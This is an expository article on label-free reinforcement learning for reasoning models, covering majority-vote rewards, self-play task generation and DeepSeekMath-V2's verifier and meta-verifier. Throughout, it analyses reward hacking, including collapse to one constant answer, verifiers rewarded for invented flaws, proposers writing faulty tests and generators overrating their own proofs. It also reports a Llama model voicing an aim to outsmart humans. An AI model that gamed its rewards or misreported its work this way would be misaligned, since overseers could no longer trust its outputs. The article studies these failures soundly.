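Suppose a model answers a question 16 times. Ten answers make the same mistake, four are correct, and two are wrong in other ways. The vote rewards the ten matching answers, so the GRPO formula gives each of them an advantage of +0.77 and the other six −1.29. Training then makes the correct answers rarer. Grading with an answer key would have given each correct answer +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Once all 16 answers make the same mistake, every advantage is zero, so training on the vote can no longer correct it.

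If the ten matching answers are correct instead, the vote and the answer key give the same rewards, so the model learns as much as it would from labelled data. The method's success therefore depends first on how often the majority is right.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model this way, using 32 answers to each problem. At its peak, the model's accuracy on held-out competition problems had roughly doubled. When the training problems came from two easier collections, the model did as well as one trained with an answer key. When it was trained on DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, its accuracy climbed for 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained with the key kept improving.

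The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy maximizes the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, asked whether better engineering could prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO with majority voting and with four rewards for confidence, and tuned each method separately. Performance eventually fell in nearly every setting, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition. Performance declined more slowly with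 majority voting.

Their analysis describes what all these rewards have in common, which they call sharpening: training strengthens whatever the model already prefers. If *p* is the current probability of the majority answer, a fully optimised round of training raises it to

*p* × e^(1/β) / (*p* × e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous version. Starting from 10 answers in 16 and taking β = 1 for illustration, the probability goes from 62.5% to 82%, then 92%, then 97%. Real training moves only part of the way in each step. Nothing in the formula refers to the correct answer.

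He and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 100%, provided that the majority answer stays the same and every update strengthens it. This explains how a mistake becomes entrenched, but it doesn't fully explain the collapse. If the model settled on its original majority answer to every question, its accuracy would match that of the original majority vote, which is usually higher than that of a single attempt. For accuracy to fall as far as it did, training on some questions must also have changed the majority answers to others.

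The remedies in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* fit this explanation. When the researchers collected the original model's majority answers once and kept them fixed, training stayed stable and reached a similar accuracy, because the model could no longer earn reward by giving the same answer to everything. Training on the easiest third of DAPO also prevented the collapse for three passes through the data, and gave results comparable to training on the whole set with an answer key. Choosing that third didn't require a key, because the size of the majority served as a measure of difficulty. A third option is to stop training when accuracy peaks, which requires only a small labelled test set.

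The starting model matters as much as the problems. Under the same vote-based training, reward accuracy (how well the votes' rewards matched those of an answer key) fell almost to zero by step 200 for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 80% for a related model that had already learned from reasoning examples. Across seven models, He and colleagues found that models that took longer to collapse also gained more from later training with an answer key. They propose using the collapse step to choose a model, which they say takes little compute and no labels, though reward accuracy as they define it requires the true answers.

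When trained on 32 or 128 problems, the model didn't collapse within 600 steps, but with 512 or more it did. In another test, the researchers picked 32 problems on which the majority was almost always wrong. The model learned those wrong answers and still improved on other competition problems. He and colleagues suggest that training on a few problems changes the model only locally and that sharpening helps wherever the model's preferred answer is right. They also mention earlier work that attributes early gains to learning the expected answer format. If that accounts for much of the improvement, a rising test score in the first few hundred steps is weak evidence that the model is learning mathematics from the votes.

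Self-grading did hold up on one task that is very easy to check. In experiments by He and colleagues, small models trained on Countdown, a puzzle of writing an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, and judged their own solutions. The accuracy of a model's verdicts fell around step 200, as the model began to exploit them when generating solutions, but then recovered, and true performance kept rising. An instruction-trained model improved from just above 60% to over 80% with either of two checking prompts. The base model of the same size learned with only one of the prompts.

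## Models that set their own tasks (2025)

Majority voting removes the need for an answer key, but someone still has to write the questions. In 2025 several groups had models write those too. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Absolute Zero* that experts may soon be unable to write checkable problems fast enough, and that a system that surpassed people might learn little from human-written problems. A fixed set of problems also becomes less useful as the solver improves, because it gets more of them right every time and still fails others every time, and neither kind gives GRPO a learning signal. A proposer that tracked the solver's level could keep supplying problems it solves only some of the time.

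The idea comes from asymmetric self-play in robotics. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as rewarding one agent for setting tasks that a second agent fails, and the second agent for completing them. A language model rewarded only when the solver fails could write impossible problems, so the 2025 systems reward problems that the solver sometimes gets right.

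### Absolute Zero: the executor supplies the answers

In Absolute Zero, one model both proposes and solves tasks. Each task is built from a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples and a short message. Training starts with one program that returns its input unchanged, which the model uses to write a starter set of tasks.

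For the first two kinds of task, a turn goes as follows:

1. The proposer reads several past tasks and writes a different program with an input.
2. A Python executor runs the program. It rejects the task if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses a banned package, or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The executor records the output, which becomes the correct answer.
4. The solver attempts the task several times, and the executor checks each attempt. If the solver has to find an input, any input that produces the right output counts.
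5. Both roles' rewards update the same weights.

For the third kind, the proposer takes an existing program and writes new inputs and the message. The solver sees half of the input-output pairs and must write a program that also works on the other half.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If *s* is the solve rate, the proposer earns

0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1, and 1 − *s* otherwise

Badly formatted responses lose a point. The proposer's reward is highest for tasks that the solver nearly always fails, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours tasks of moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the proposer receives 0.875 if the solver succeeds once and 0.5 if it succeeds four times.

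A valid task joins the pool of past tasks even if its reward was zero. The filter for this pool therefore checks whether a program runs and gives the same output each time, but not whether a model can learn anything from the task.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model still improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of code and maths tests, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Its maths average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though it had trained only on programs. Gains grew with model size, from about 6 points at 3 billion parameters to 13 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from an existing method that uses human-written problems.

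Rewarding the proposer contributed little to the gain. On the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model, full training raised the average from 39.8 to 46.8, and training only the solver raised it to 45.4. Leaving past tasks out of the proposer's prompt lowered the average more, to 43.8. The researchers suggest that past tasks help by making new ones more varied.

In *Reproducing Absolute Zero*, an independent attempt to repeat the work, the solver often failed to format its answers correctly, which kept its accuracy low. The proposer's reward also stayed low until about step 180.

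Zhao and colleagues also describe several ideas that didn't work. One was to make tasks harder by having the proposer build new programs out of old ones, so that a new function *f* would process the result of an old function *g*. The proposer often wrote an *f* that returned *g*'s result unchanged, which made the composite task no harder than the original. They suggest penalising this shortcut, but they dropped composite tasks instead.

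Some programs also revealed the answer in a global variable, which is defined outside the function and was visible to the solver. Performance fell when the researchers removed these variables, so they left them in. They suggest that the proposer couldn't learn properly from rewards for programs that had been changed after it wrote them, and that the solver may still reason usefully when it can see the answer. Removing comments also lowered performance, possibly because comments contain hints that make otherwise impossible tasks solvable. The executor checks only the answer, which may not be enough to distinguish a leak from a helpful hint.

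In a failure unrelated to the tasks' quality, the Llama model occasionally wrote worrying reasoning, including an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers concluded that self-play without human data still needs human oversight.

### R-Zero: the solver's votes supply the answers

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them, and trains the copies in turn. Most mathematics questions don't come with a program that computes the answer, so *R-Zero* takes the Solver's majority answer as correct.

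While the Challenger trains, the Solver's weights stay fixed. The Solver answers each question 10 times, and its most frequent answer becomes the label. If *p* is the share of answers that match the label, the question earns

1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|

The reward is highest when exactly half of the answers match. A question without the required tags earns nothing.

A Challenger could collect this reward repeatedly with small variations on one good question, so the researchers added a repetition penalty. They group questions with overlapping wording, measured by BLEU score, and subtract each group's share of the batch from the reward of every question in it. If 30 questions in a batch of 100 are grouped together, each loses 0.3, though no reward falls below zero. BLEU compares words, so two questions that need the same method can escape the penalty if their wording differs enough.

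The updated Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver answers each 10 times. A question enters the training set only if between three and seven answers match the label. The Solver is trained with GRPO on these questions and their labels, and the cycle starts again.

Over three cycles, Qwen3-4B's average on maths tests rose from 42.6 to between 49.1 and 49.9, depending on the table in the paper. Qwen3-8B gained about 5 points. Both models beat Absolute Zero on these tests in the researchers' own comparison. Qwen3-4B also improved on general reasoning tests, from 26.3 to 31.2 in the tables, but the gain in the abstract is 7.5 points.

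Training the Challenger helped the smaller model much more than the larger one. With questions from an untrained Challenger, Qwen3-4B reached 45.0 and Qwen3-8B reached 52.1, only 1.6 points below its score with a trained Challenger. In tests on the smaller model, removing the repetition penalty lowered the maths score by 3.3 points. Removing the filter lowered the maths score by 1.7 points and the general reasoning score by 4.5, which erased nearly all of the improvement in general reasoning.

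The models improved at first, then declined. The 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one cycle, the 1.7-billion model after two and the 4-billion model after three. In the fourth cycle, the 4-billion model fell from 49.1 to 46.5, still well above where it started. The researchers conclude that a larger model delays the decline but doesn't prevent it.

The share of correct labels also fell as the questions became harder, from 79% in the first iteration, according to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*. Wrong labels reward wrong answers, so this probably contributed to the decline. However, the 4-billion-parameter model's score kept rising slowly through the third cycle, even as the labels got worse.

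R-Zero's rules make unreliable labels more likely. The Challenger gets the highest reward for questions on which the Solver's ten answers are evenly divided, and the filter discards questions on which eight or more answers agree, many of which would have had reliable labels. The filter keeps questions on which only three answers match, so a label can enter training even though seven of the ten answers differed from it. Huang, Yu and colleagues defend the filter as a quality check because very low agreement often indicates a badly posed question. That is a reasonable defense of discarding questions with very low agreement, but the filter can still keep a question that has two plausible readings.

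### Matching the check to the task

*Self-Questioning Language Models* checks some answers by voting and others by execution. People supply only a prompt that names a topic, such as algebra word problems. The researchers considered asking the proposer for the answer too, but saw no reason to trust it over the solver's, since the two roles share weights. They chose the check according to the generation-verification gap. Checking a sum takes about as much work as computing it, so for arithmetic and algebra the solver's majority answer becomes the label. Testing a program is often easier than writing one, so for programming the proposer also writes five tests, and the solver's program is run on them.

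With voting, the proposer earns 1 if some but not all of the solver's four answers agree, and 0 otherwise. In programming, the solver's reward is the fraction of the five tests that its program passes, and the proposer earns 1 if the program passes some but not all of them.

The proposer can gain from writing a faulty test under the programming reward. If the solver writes a correct program and all five tests are right, the program passes them all and the proposer gets nothing. But if one test expects the wrong output, the same program passes only four and the proposer gets full reward. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but the audit of program repairs in the first section found that models often write faulty tests.

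The 3-billion-parameter models improved on all three topics. These are averages of three runs, taking the best test score from each run, which flatters them somewhat:

| Test | Before training | Reward for correct format only | Self-play, proposer never updated | Full self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 82.6% | 93.4% | 94.8% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 55.3% | 56.3% | 60.0% |
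| Codeforces programming problems | 32.0% | not applicable | 34.3% | 39.1% |

In multiplication, most of the gain came from practising on the questions. In algebra, rewarding only the answer's format produced 11 of the 16 points gained. Updating the proposer helped most in programming, where the test had only 123 problems.

The researchers chose one of the paper's samples to show questions becoming harder, but it also shows how a majority vote can produce a wrong label. After 20 steps, the proposer wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which equals about 235.69. The solver dropped the fraction and answered 235. If most of its attempts do the same, 235 becomes the label. The researchers acknowledge this risk and say that nothing in their system checks whether the questions are reasonable.

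### Easy to solve, easy to grade and useful to train on

All three systems use the solve rate, or the agreement among the solver's answers, as a sign that a task is worth training on. But a task can be easy to solve, easy to grade or useful without being the other two. For example, a model can easily summarise a story, but no simple program can grade the summary. Factoring a huge number may be beyond the model, even though a program can check the factors instantly. A task is useful if training on it improves the solver on other tasks. None of these rewards measures that, though some proposer rewards from 2026 try to.

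This table gives the proposer's reward under each rule if the solver makes eight attempts. For Absolute Zero, the first column counts correct answers. For the other two, it counts attempts that gave the most common answer, so it can't be zero.

| Attempts that count | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, before the repetition penalty | Self-Questioning, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0 |
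| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ambiguous question can earn the maximum reward in R-Zero even if the solver makes no calculation errors. Some people read "What is 12 ÷ 2(1 + 2)?" as (12 ÷ 2) × 3, which is 18, and others as 12 ÷ 6, which is 2. If four of the solver's answers are 18 and four are 2, then *p* is ½ and the reward is 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. Whichever answer becomes the label, training will penalize a legitimate reading.

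A solver might get a sound but hard question right only once in eight attempts. With an answer key, *p* would be ⅛ and the reward 1 − 2 × ⅜ = 0.25. Voting gives the same reward if all eight answers differ or if the seven wrong answers agree, because ⅛ and ⅞ are equally far from one half. When the seven agree, the label is also wrong. If exactly four of the wrong answers agree, the reward rises to 1 and the label is still wrong.

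Aiming for one half makes sense because the training signal in GRPO is strongest when half the answers in a group earn the reward. The average absolute advantage is then 1. With one success in eight it is still 0.66, provided an answer key decides which answer is right. R-Zero's formula gives a question with that success rate only a quarter of the maximum, so it undervalues hard questions even if only the strength of the training signal matters.

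Absolute Zero avoids ambiguous questions, because running a program gives one answer. But its reward can favour tasks that are hard for an uninteresting reason. Suppose a program scrambles a number from 1 to 8 through so much arithmetic that the solver can only guess which number went in. A guess is right about once in eight attempts, so the proposer's reward is about 0.875, close to the maximum. Even though the grading is perfect, the solver learns to repeat whatever reasoning happened to come before a lucky guess.

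Automatic grading also limits which tasks a model can set, before any reward is given. Absolute Zero accepts only programs that give the same output every time, and its instructions rule out randomness, dates, files and network requests. The model therefore cannot practise, for example, finding a fault that appears only occasionally. Zhao and colleagues call programs with random behaviour important but leave them for later work. R-Zero uses only mathematics problems because their answers are easy to compare. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, the programming tasks take a list of whole numbers and return a number or another list, and the algebra problems must have a unique solution. A proposer can become very good at choosing among such tasks without ever writing one that requires a proof, an explanation or a judgment about which of two designs is better.

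The filters also let some bad tasks through. If the proposer ignored its instructions and wrote a program that flips a fair coin, the program would have an even chance of passing Absolute Zero's check, because two runs give the same output half the time. Experiments from 2026 measured the effect of larger numbers of unsound tasks in the pool.

### What a proof leaves open

Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, replaced votes and tests with Verus, a formal verifier for Rust programs. The proposer writes a specification, which describes the permitted inputs and what must be true of the output, and the solver writes a program with supporting proof steps. Any program Verus accepts meets the specification for every permitted input, whereas tests check only a sample of inputs.

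The solver makes 10 attempts at each specification, and the researchers fine-tune the original model on at most one accepted program per specification. They avoided GRPO because Verus sometimes rejects correct programs. GRPO would have made the model less likely to write such programs, while this method only discards them.

The proposer gets no reward. The researchers label earlier specifications by solve rate, with 80% or more counted as easy, 20% to just under 80% as medium, above zero but under 20% as hard, and zero as impossible. They show the proposer three labelled examples from each class and ask for a new specification of a given difficulty. This gave them only loose control over difficulty. The average solve rate was 55% for specifications meant to be easy and 36% for those meant to be hard, with wide overlap between the two groups.

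The paper compares the method with prompting alone and with repeated training on the starting problems. All training used a 3-billion-parameter model. In the first two rows, the model was trained on one collection, Dafny2Verus, and tested on problems from another. In the last three, it trained on the specifications used in the test, but never on human-written solutions. The figures are the share of problems solved in a single attempt.

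| Test | Prompting alone | Training on starting problems | Training with proposed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (basic programming), new problems | 6.5% | 11.0% | 25.3% |
| HumanEval, new problems | 7.2% | 11.0% | 16.2% |
| Dafny2Verus, practised | 24.1% | 34.5% | 65.6% |
| MBPP, practised | 6.5% | 3.8% | 36.8% |
| HumanEval, practised | 7.2% | 5.6% | 19.1% |

The paper's headline 9.6-fold improvement comes from the fourth row, where the comparison method did worse than prompting alone. The first two rows are better evidence that the model learned something general, and their gains are still large. Those gains depended on verification, because the MBPP score fell from 25.3% to 11.3% when the researchers trained on every program regardless of the verdict. Removing the difficulty labels lowered the average over all measures by 5.6%, and using the same examples in every prompt lowered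 it by 10.6%. As in Absolute Zero, variety seems to have mattered more than precise difficulty. Proposing more problems raised the MBPP score but not the HumanEval score, which stayed at about 14% as the number of problems per round rose from 4,000 to 32,000.

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is a good one. Suppose a specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in ascending order. Verus will correctly accept a program that always returns an empty list, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. A specification is weaker still if its conditions on the input contradict each other, because then no input is permitted and every program meets it.

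Wilf and colleagues filter the specifications before the solver sees them. Verus checks each one with a placeholder in place of the program, and assumes without proof that the placeholder meets the specification. On average, only 47.7% of the distinct specifications passed. The filter saved computing time by removing malformed specifications, which the solver could never have solved. But because of that assumption, it can't detect specifications that no real program could meet, or ones that every program would meet.

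Those two defects have different consequences. If no program can meet a specification, the solver fails every time and nothing enters its training data. The specification still gets the label "impossible", which also covers specifications that are too hard for now, and it may serve as an example for the proposer. If almost any program can meet a specification, the solver succeeds, the specification counts as easy, and a correct proof of something trivial becomes training data. The gains on new problems indicate that enough of the specifications were useful, but the paper does not report how many were trivial.

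## A second model that checks the verifier (2025)

Verus can check a Rust program because the program and its specification are both written in formal languages. Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, which tools like Verus can't check directly. Developers had mostly avoided this by training models on questions with numerical answers and comparing the models' answers with a key, but many problems that ask for a proof have no numerical answer. Training on such problems requires a language model as the verifier, so hallucinated flaws become a problem again.

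### A bug report and its review

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a system for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students. They first published it in July 2025. It involves no training. One existing model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, plays every role under different prompts:

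1. The model writes a solution.
2. It reviews and improves the solution. Gemini can spend at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning on one query, too few for a typical olympiad problem, so this step gives it a second allowance.
3. Acting as the verifier, it checks the solution line by line and writes a bug report. The report separates critical errors, such as a false statement or a logical fallacy, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete.
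4. Optionally, it reviews the bug report and deletes any issue that isn't real.
5. It revises the solution using the report, and the system returns to step 3.
6. The system accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times out of five. It rejects one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

Step 4 is a simple, untrained form of meta-verification. It can delete invented flaws from the report, but it is not meant to add flaws that the verifier missed. To find those, Huang and Yang rely on repetition, since a verifier that overlooks an error in one round may catch it in the next.

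Huang and Yang also limit the damage from invented flaws that survive the review. In step 5 the model considers each reported issue, and if it disagrees, it rewrites the passage to prevent the misunderstanding. This makes the proof longer and clearer without changing the argument. They compare this step to an author's response to a mistaken referee.

The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad with each of three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. MathArena, an independent evaluation project, had tested the same models without it. Each model wrote 32 solutions to a problem and chose its best one for human grading. The models scored between 21.4% and 38.1%. MathArena later ran Huang and Yang's code on a 2025 competition for university students, where Gemini scored 94.5% with the system and 57.7% without it.

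The second test is stronger evidence because outsiders ran it on problems that appeared after the code was public. But both tests compare the whole loop with the model alone, so neither shows how much the review of bug reports contributed or how often the verifier was wrong. Huang and Yang write that "we do not have quantitative results on its effectiveness". They say, based on long use, that the verifier seldom misses critical errors and that a few more runs would very likely catch any it did miss. They also found that it sometimes reports gaps that no mathematician would consider gaps.

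Later work gives reasons to doubt the part about misses. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), ordinary verifiers repeatedly accepted some of the same invalid proofs across three trials. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems, reports that a model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs even when it checked them in a separate call.

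### A verifier that earned full marks for invented flaws

Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made the second check part of training for *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a model they released in November 2025. They wanted a verifier that could judge a proof without a reference solution, so that it would also work on unsolved problems.

An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs for 17,503 contest problems that require them, revising each proof over several rounds because its first attempts were short and full of errors. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound overall logic but small errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or a critical gap.

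The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis listing any defects, and gives a score on the same scale. In the first version of the training, an analysis in the required format earned

score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

The fourth line of the proof from the first section divides by a quantity that may be zero, and an expert gives the proof 0. A verifier that invents an error in line nine and also gives 0 earns 1 − |0 − 0| = 1, the full reward. If GRPO compares four analyses that all give 0, two citing the real flaw and two citing invented ones, all four rewards are 1 and every advantage is zero, so training does not favor the analyses that cite the real flaw.

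This loophole, which Shao and colleagues call a "critical vulnerability", exists only for flawed proofs. If the verifier invents a defect in a sound proof, it loses half its reward for giving a score of 0.5 and all of it for giving 0.

### Multiplying by the meta-verifier's score

To close the loophole, the researchers had mathematicians rate the first verifier's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1. They trained a meta-verifier to predict these ratings, with the same kind of reward as the verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and scores the analysis as follows:

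- 0 if every reported defect is unfounded;
- 0.5 if some reported defects are real and others are unfounded;
- 0.5 if the reported defects are all real, or there are none, but the analysis is worded inaccurately or its score doesn't follow from its findings;
- 1 otherwise.

The verifier's new reward is the product

format reward × score reward × meta-verifier's score

where the format reward is 1 for a properly formatted analysis and 0 for any other. The table applies it to the proof with the faulty fourth line, assuming that the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

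| Verifier's analysis | Verifier's score | Old reward | Meta-verifier's score | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the real flaw in line four | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cites the real flaw and an invented one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cites only an invented flaw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cites the real flaw but treats it as minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Reports no flaw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The four analyses from the GRPO example now receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so training makes the two real criticisms more likely and the two invented ones less likely. CriticGPT's human raters could penalise an invented bug only when they noticed that it was invented. Here a model whose main task is checking defects examines every one reported.

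In the last row of the table, the meta-verifier follows an instruction to treat an analysis that finds no defects as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only the score reward penalises the verifier for missing those errors, and computing that reward requires a trusted score for the proof. The instruction keeps the meta-verifier's task narrow, because it doesn't have to solve the problem or grade the proof. Shao and colleagues say that reviewing reported issues is easier than finding issues from scratch, and that models learn it from fewer examples.

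In other systems, the second model also checks for errors the verifier missed. *ScalePRM* (2025), a method for training verifiers that grade each step, includes these in the second model's prompt among the mistakes to look for. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a set of tests for proof writers and proof checkers, gives its meta-verifier a reference annotation of each proof's errors, so it can count both the errors the verifier missed and the ones it invented. Such annotations exist only for proofs that someone has already examined.

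Multiplying the two scores should also make the verifier less likely to report small defects. Suppose it finds a possible minor error in an otherwise sound proof, and the error is real with probability *q*. It can report the error and give the proof 0.5, or report nothing and give it 1. Under the old reward, reporting earned 1 if the error was real and 0.5 if it wasn't, while reporting nothing earned 0.5 if the error was real and 1 if it wasn't. Reporting therefore had the higher expected reward when *q* was above one half. Under the new reward, a false report earns 0 and the other rewards are unchanged, so reporting is better only when *q* is above two thirds, and some real but doubtful defects would go unreported.

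The published results suggest that any such effect was small overall. On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores matched the experts' as closely as before. If the verifier had stopped reporting defects, its scores for flawed proofs would have become less accurate.

The 0.96 is an average rating, not the share of reported flaws that were real. It could mean that 4% of the analyses got 0 or that 8% got 0.5, with the rest getting full marks. For 0.85, those shares would be 15% and 30%. Analyses that reported no flaws could also get full marks. More importantly, the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and training had rewarded the verifier for getting high ratings from it. Part of the rise may therefore come from analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly but a mathematician wouldn't find convincing. Expert ratings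 of the new analyses would have shown whether this happened, but the paper gives none. It also doesn't report how often the meta-verifier agreed with experts.

Shao and colleagues then trained the improved verifier on both its own data and the meta-verifier's, so that one model could do both jobs. Using one model saves effort, but the two roles can then share errors, as the roles in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* could.

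### Paying the generator to admit its mistakes

The verifier then served as the reward for a proof generator. The researchers noticed that when a generator wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct, even when the verifier could easily find the errors. They therefore trained the generator to follow each proof with an honest analysis of it, in the verifier's format. For a properly formatted response, the reward is

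0.76 × verifier's score for the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

The quality of the self-assessment is again a product: 1 minus the absolute difference between the generator's and verifier's scores for the proof, multiplied by a meta-verification score for the defects the generator reports. The meta-verification score is 1 in every row of this table.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's assessment | From the proof | From the assessment | Total |
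|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | Admits the small error, scores itself 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Claims to be correct | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 | Admits the fatal error, scores itself 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | Claims to be correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the verifier has seen a mistake, the generator always gets a higher reward for admitting it than for hiding it. The weights also prevent the generator from gaining by writing bad proofs and admitting their faults, because a bad proof with a full admission gets 0.24, while a half-right proof gets 0.38 even with no credit for its assessment. A correct proof gets the highest reward, which encourages the generator to find and repair errors before it answers.

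However, the formula measures honesty by agreement with the verifier, so it gives a generator less reward for reporting a flaw that the verifier misses than for leaving it out. Suppose the proof has a fatal flaw, but the verifier misses it and gives the proof 1. A generator that also misses the flaw, or conceals it, gets 1.00, while one that points out the flaw and scores itself 0 gets 0.76, because its score is as far as possible from the verifier's.

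### Labelling new proofs without people

As the generator improved, it wrote proofs with subtler errors, and the researchers wanted to train the verifier on them. That required new scores from experts, who needed more time as the problems got harder. To help them, the researchers first ran the verifier several times on each proof and showed the experts the issues it found. They then realised that what the experts were doing, deciding whether reported issues were real, was the meta-verifier's job. The automatic version has three steps:

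1. The verifier writes *n* independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports defects, the system generates *m* meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if the majority confirm its findings.
3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least *k* of them are valid, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis contains a confirmed defect, the proof gets the label 1. In all other cases, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

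Shao and colleagues don't give values for *n*, *m* and *k*. The examples below use eight analyses and require two valid ones.

| Proof | The eight analyses | Meta-verifier's decision | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Three give 0 for the real flaw, five give 1 | Confirms all three | 0 (right) |
| Sound | One gives 0 for an invented flaw, seven give 1 | Rejects it | 1 (right) |
| Flawed | One gives 0 for the real flaw, seven give 1 | Confirms it | None, since one is too few |
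| Sound | Two give 0 for an invented flaw, six give 1 | Confirms both | 0 (wrong) |
| Flawed | One gives 0 for the real flaw, seven give 1 | Rejects it | 1 (wrong) |
| Flawed | All eight give 1 | Has nothing to examine | 1 (wrong) |

The first row shows why this works better than a majority vote. Only three of the eight analyses found the flaw, so a majority vote would have labelled the proof correct. With this method, a minority of analyses can decide the label if review confirms their criticism. The verifier can therefore learn from flaws it notices only some of the time, which are the cases the researchers wanted.

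The last row shows the weak point. Only analyses that report a defect go to the meta-verifier, so it never checks a flaw that every analysis misses. The flawed proof then enters the training data with the label 1. When the verifier trains on this proof, an analysis that finds the flaw and scores the proof 0 gets a reward of 1 − |0 − 1| = 0, while one that misses the flaw gets full reward. Training therefore makes the verifier less likely to report the flaw, and the next generator receives full marks for proofs that contain it.

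More analyses help only if each has some chance of catching the flaw. If the chance is 30% and the analyses are independent, all eight miss it about 6% of the time. If the chance is 5%, they all miss it about 66% of the time. The procedure therefore improves detection most for flaws the verifier already catches sometimes, and it can reinforce the verifier's failure to detect those it never catches.

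This follows from the rules, but nobody has measured how often it happened in DeepSeek's training. The automatic procedure completely replaced human annotation in the last two training iterations. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks showed the labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but they give no figure and don't say how many proofs the experts checked. They also don't report agreement separately for proofs labelled 1. Overall agreement could be high even if many of the hardest flawed proofs had the wrong label, because those would be a small share of the total.

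The generator and its judges learn from each other's output, and the training schedule also starts them from related weights. In each iteration, the researchers trained the verifier first and then started the generator from the verifier's weights. From the second iteration on, the verifier started from a model that combined the skills of both roles.

### Who graded the proofs

Some of the results for the finished model, DeepSeekMath-V2, depend on its own verifier. The researchers compared it with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems about as hard as those in China's national high-school league. DeepSeekMath-V2 did best in all five areas of mathematics tested, but the grades came from a majority of eight analyses by DeepSeek's final verifier. DeepSeekMath-V2 had trained to satisfy earlier versions of that verifier and the other models had not, so the comparison favours it.

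The same problem affects a test on 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 olympiad. The generator could revise each proof up to seven times, using its own assessments. The verifier gave higher grades after more revisions, and the proofs the generator rated highest got better grades than the average proof. This shows that the generator had learned to predict and satisfy the verifier, but the results would look much the same if both had overlooked the same errors.

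For the contest results, mathematicians graded the proofs. The system searched for these proofs with far more computation:

1. The final generator writes 64 proofs of a problem, then acts as the verifier and writes 64 analyses of each.
2. The system keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report defects.
3. The generator writes one revised proof for each pair, 512 in all, and these update the pool.
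4. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

The experts then assessed the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems on the 2025 IMO. It solved four on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and got partial credit for a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, solving 11 of the 12 problems and making only minor errors on the other. The best human score was 90. DeepSeek's experts also graded the model on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems from Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble* reports scores of 99.0% on the easier half and 61.9% on the harder half.

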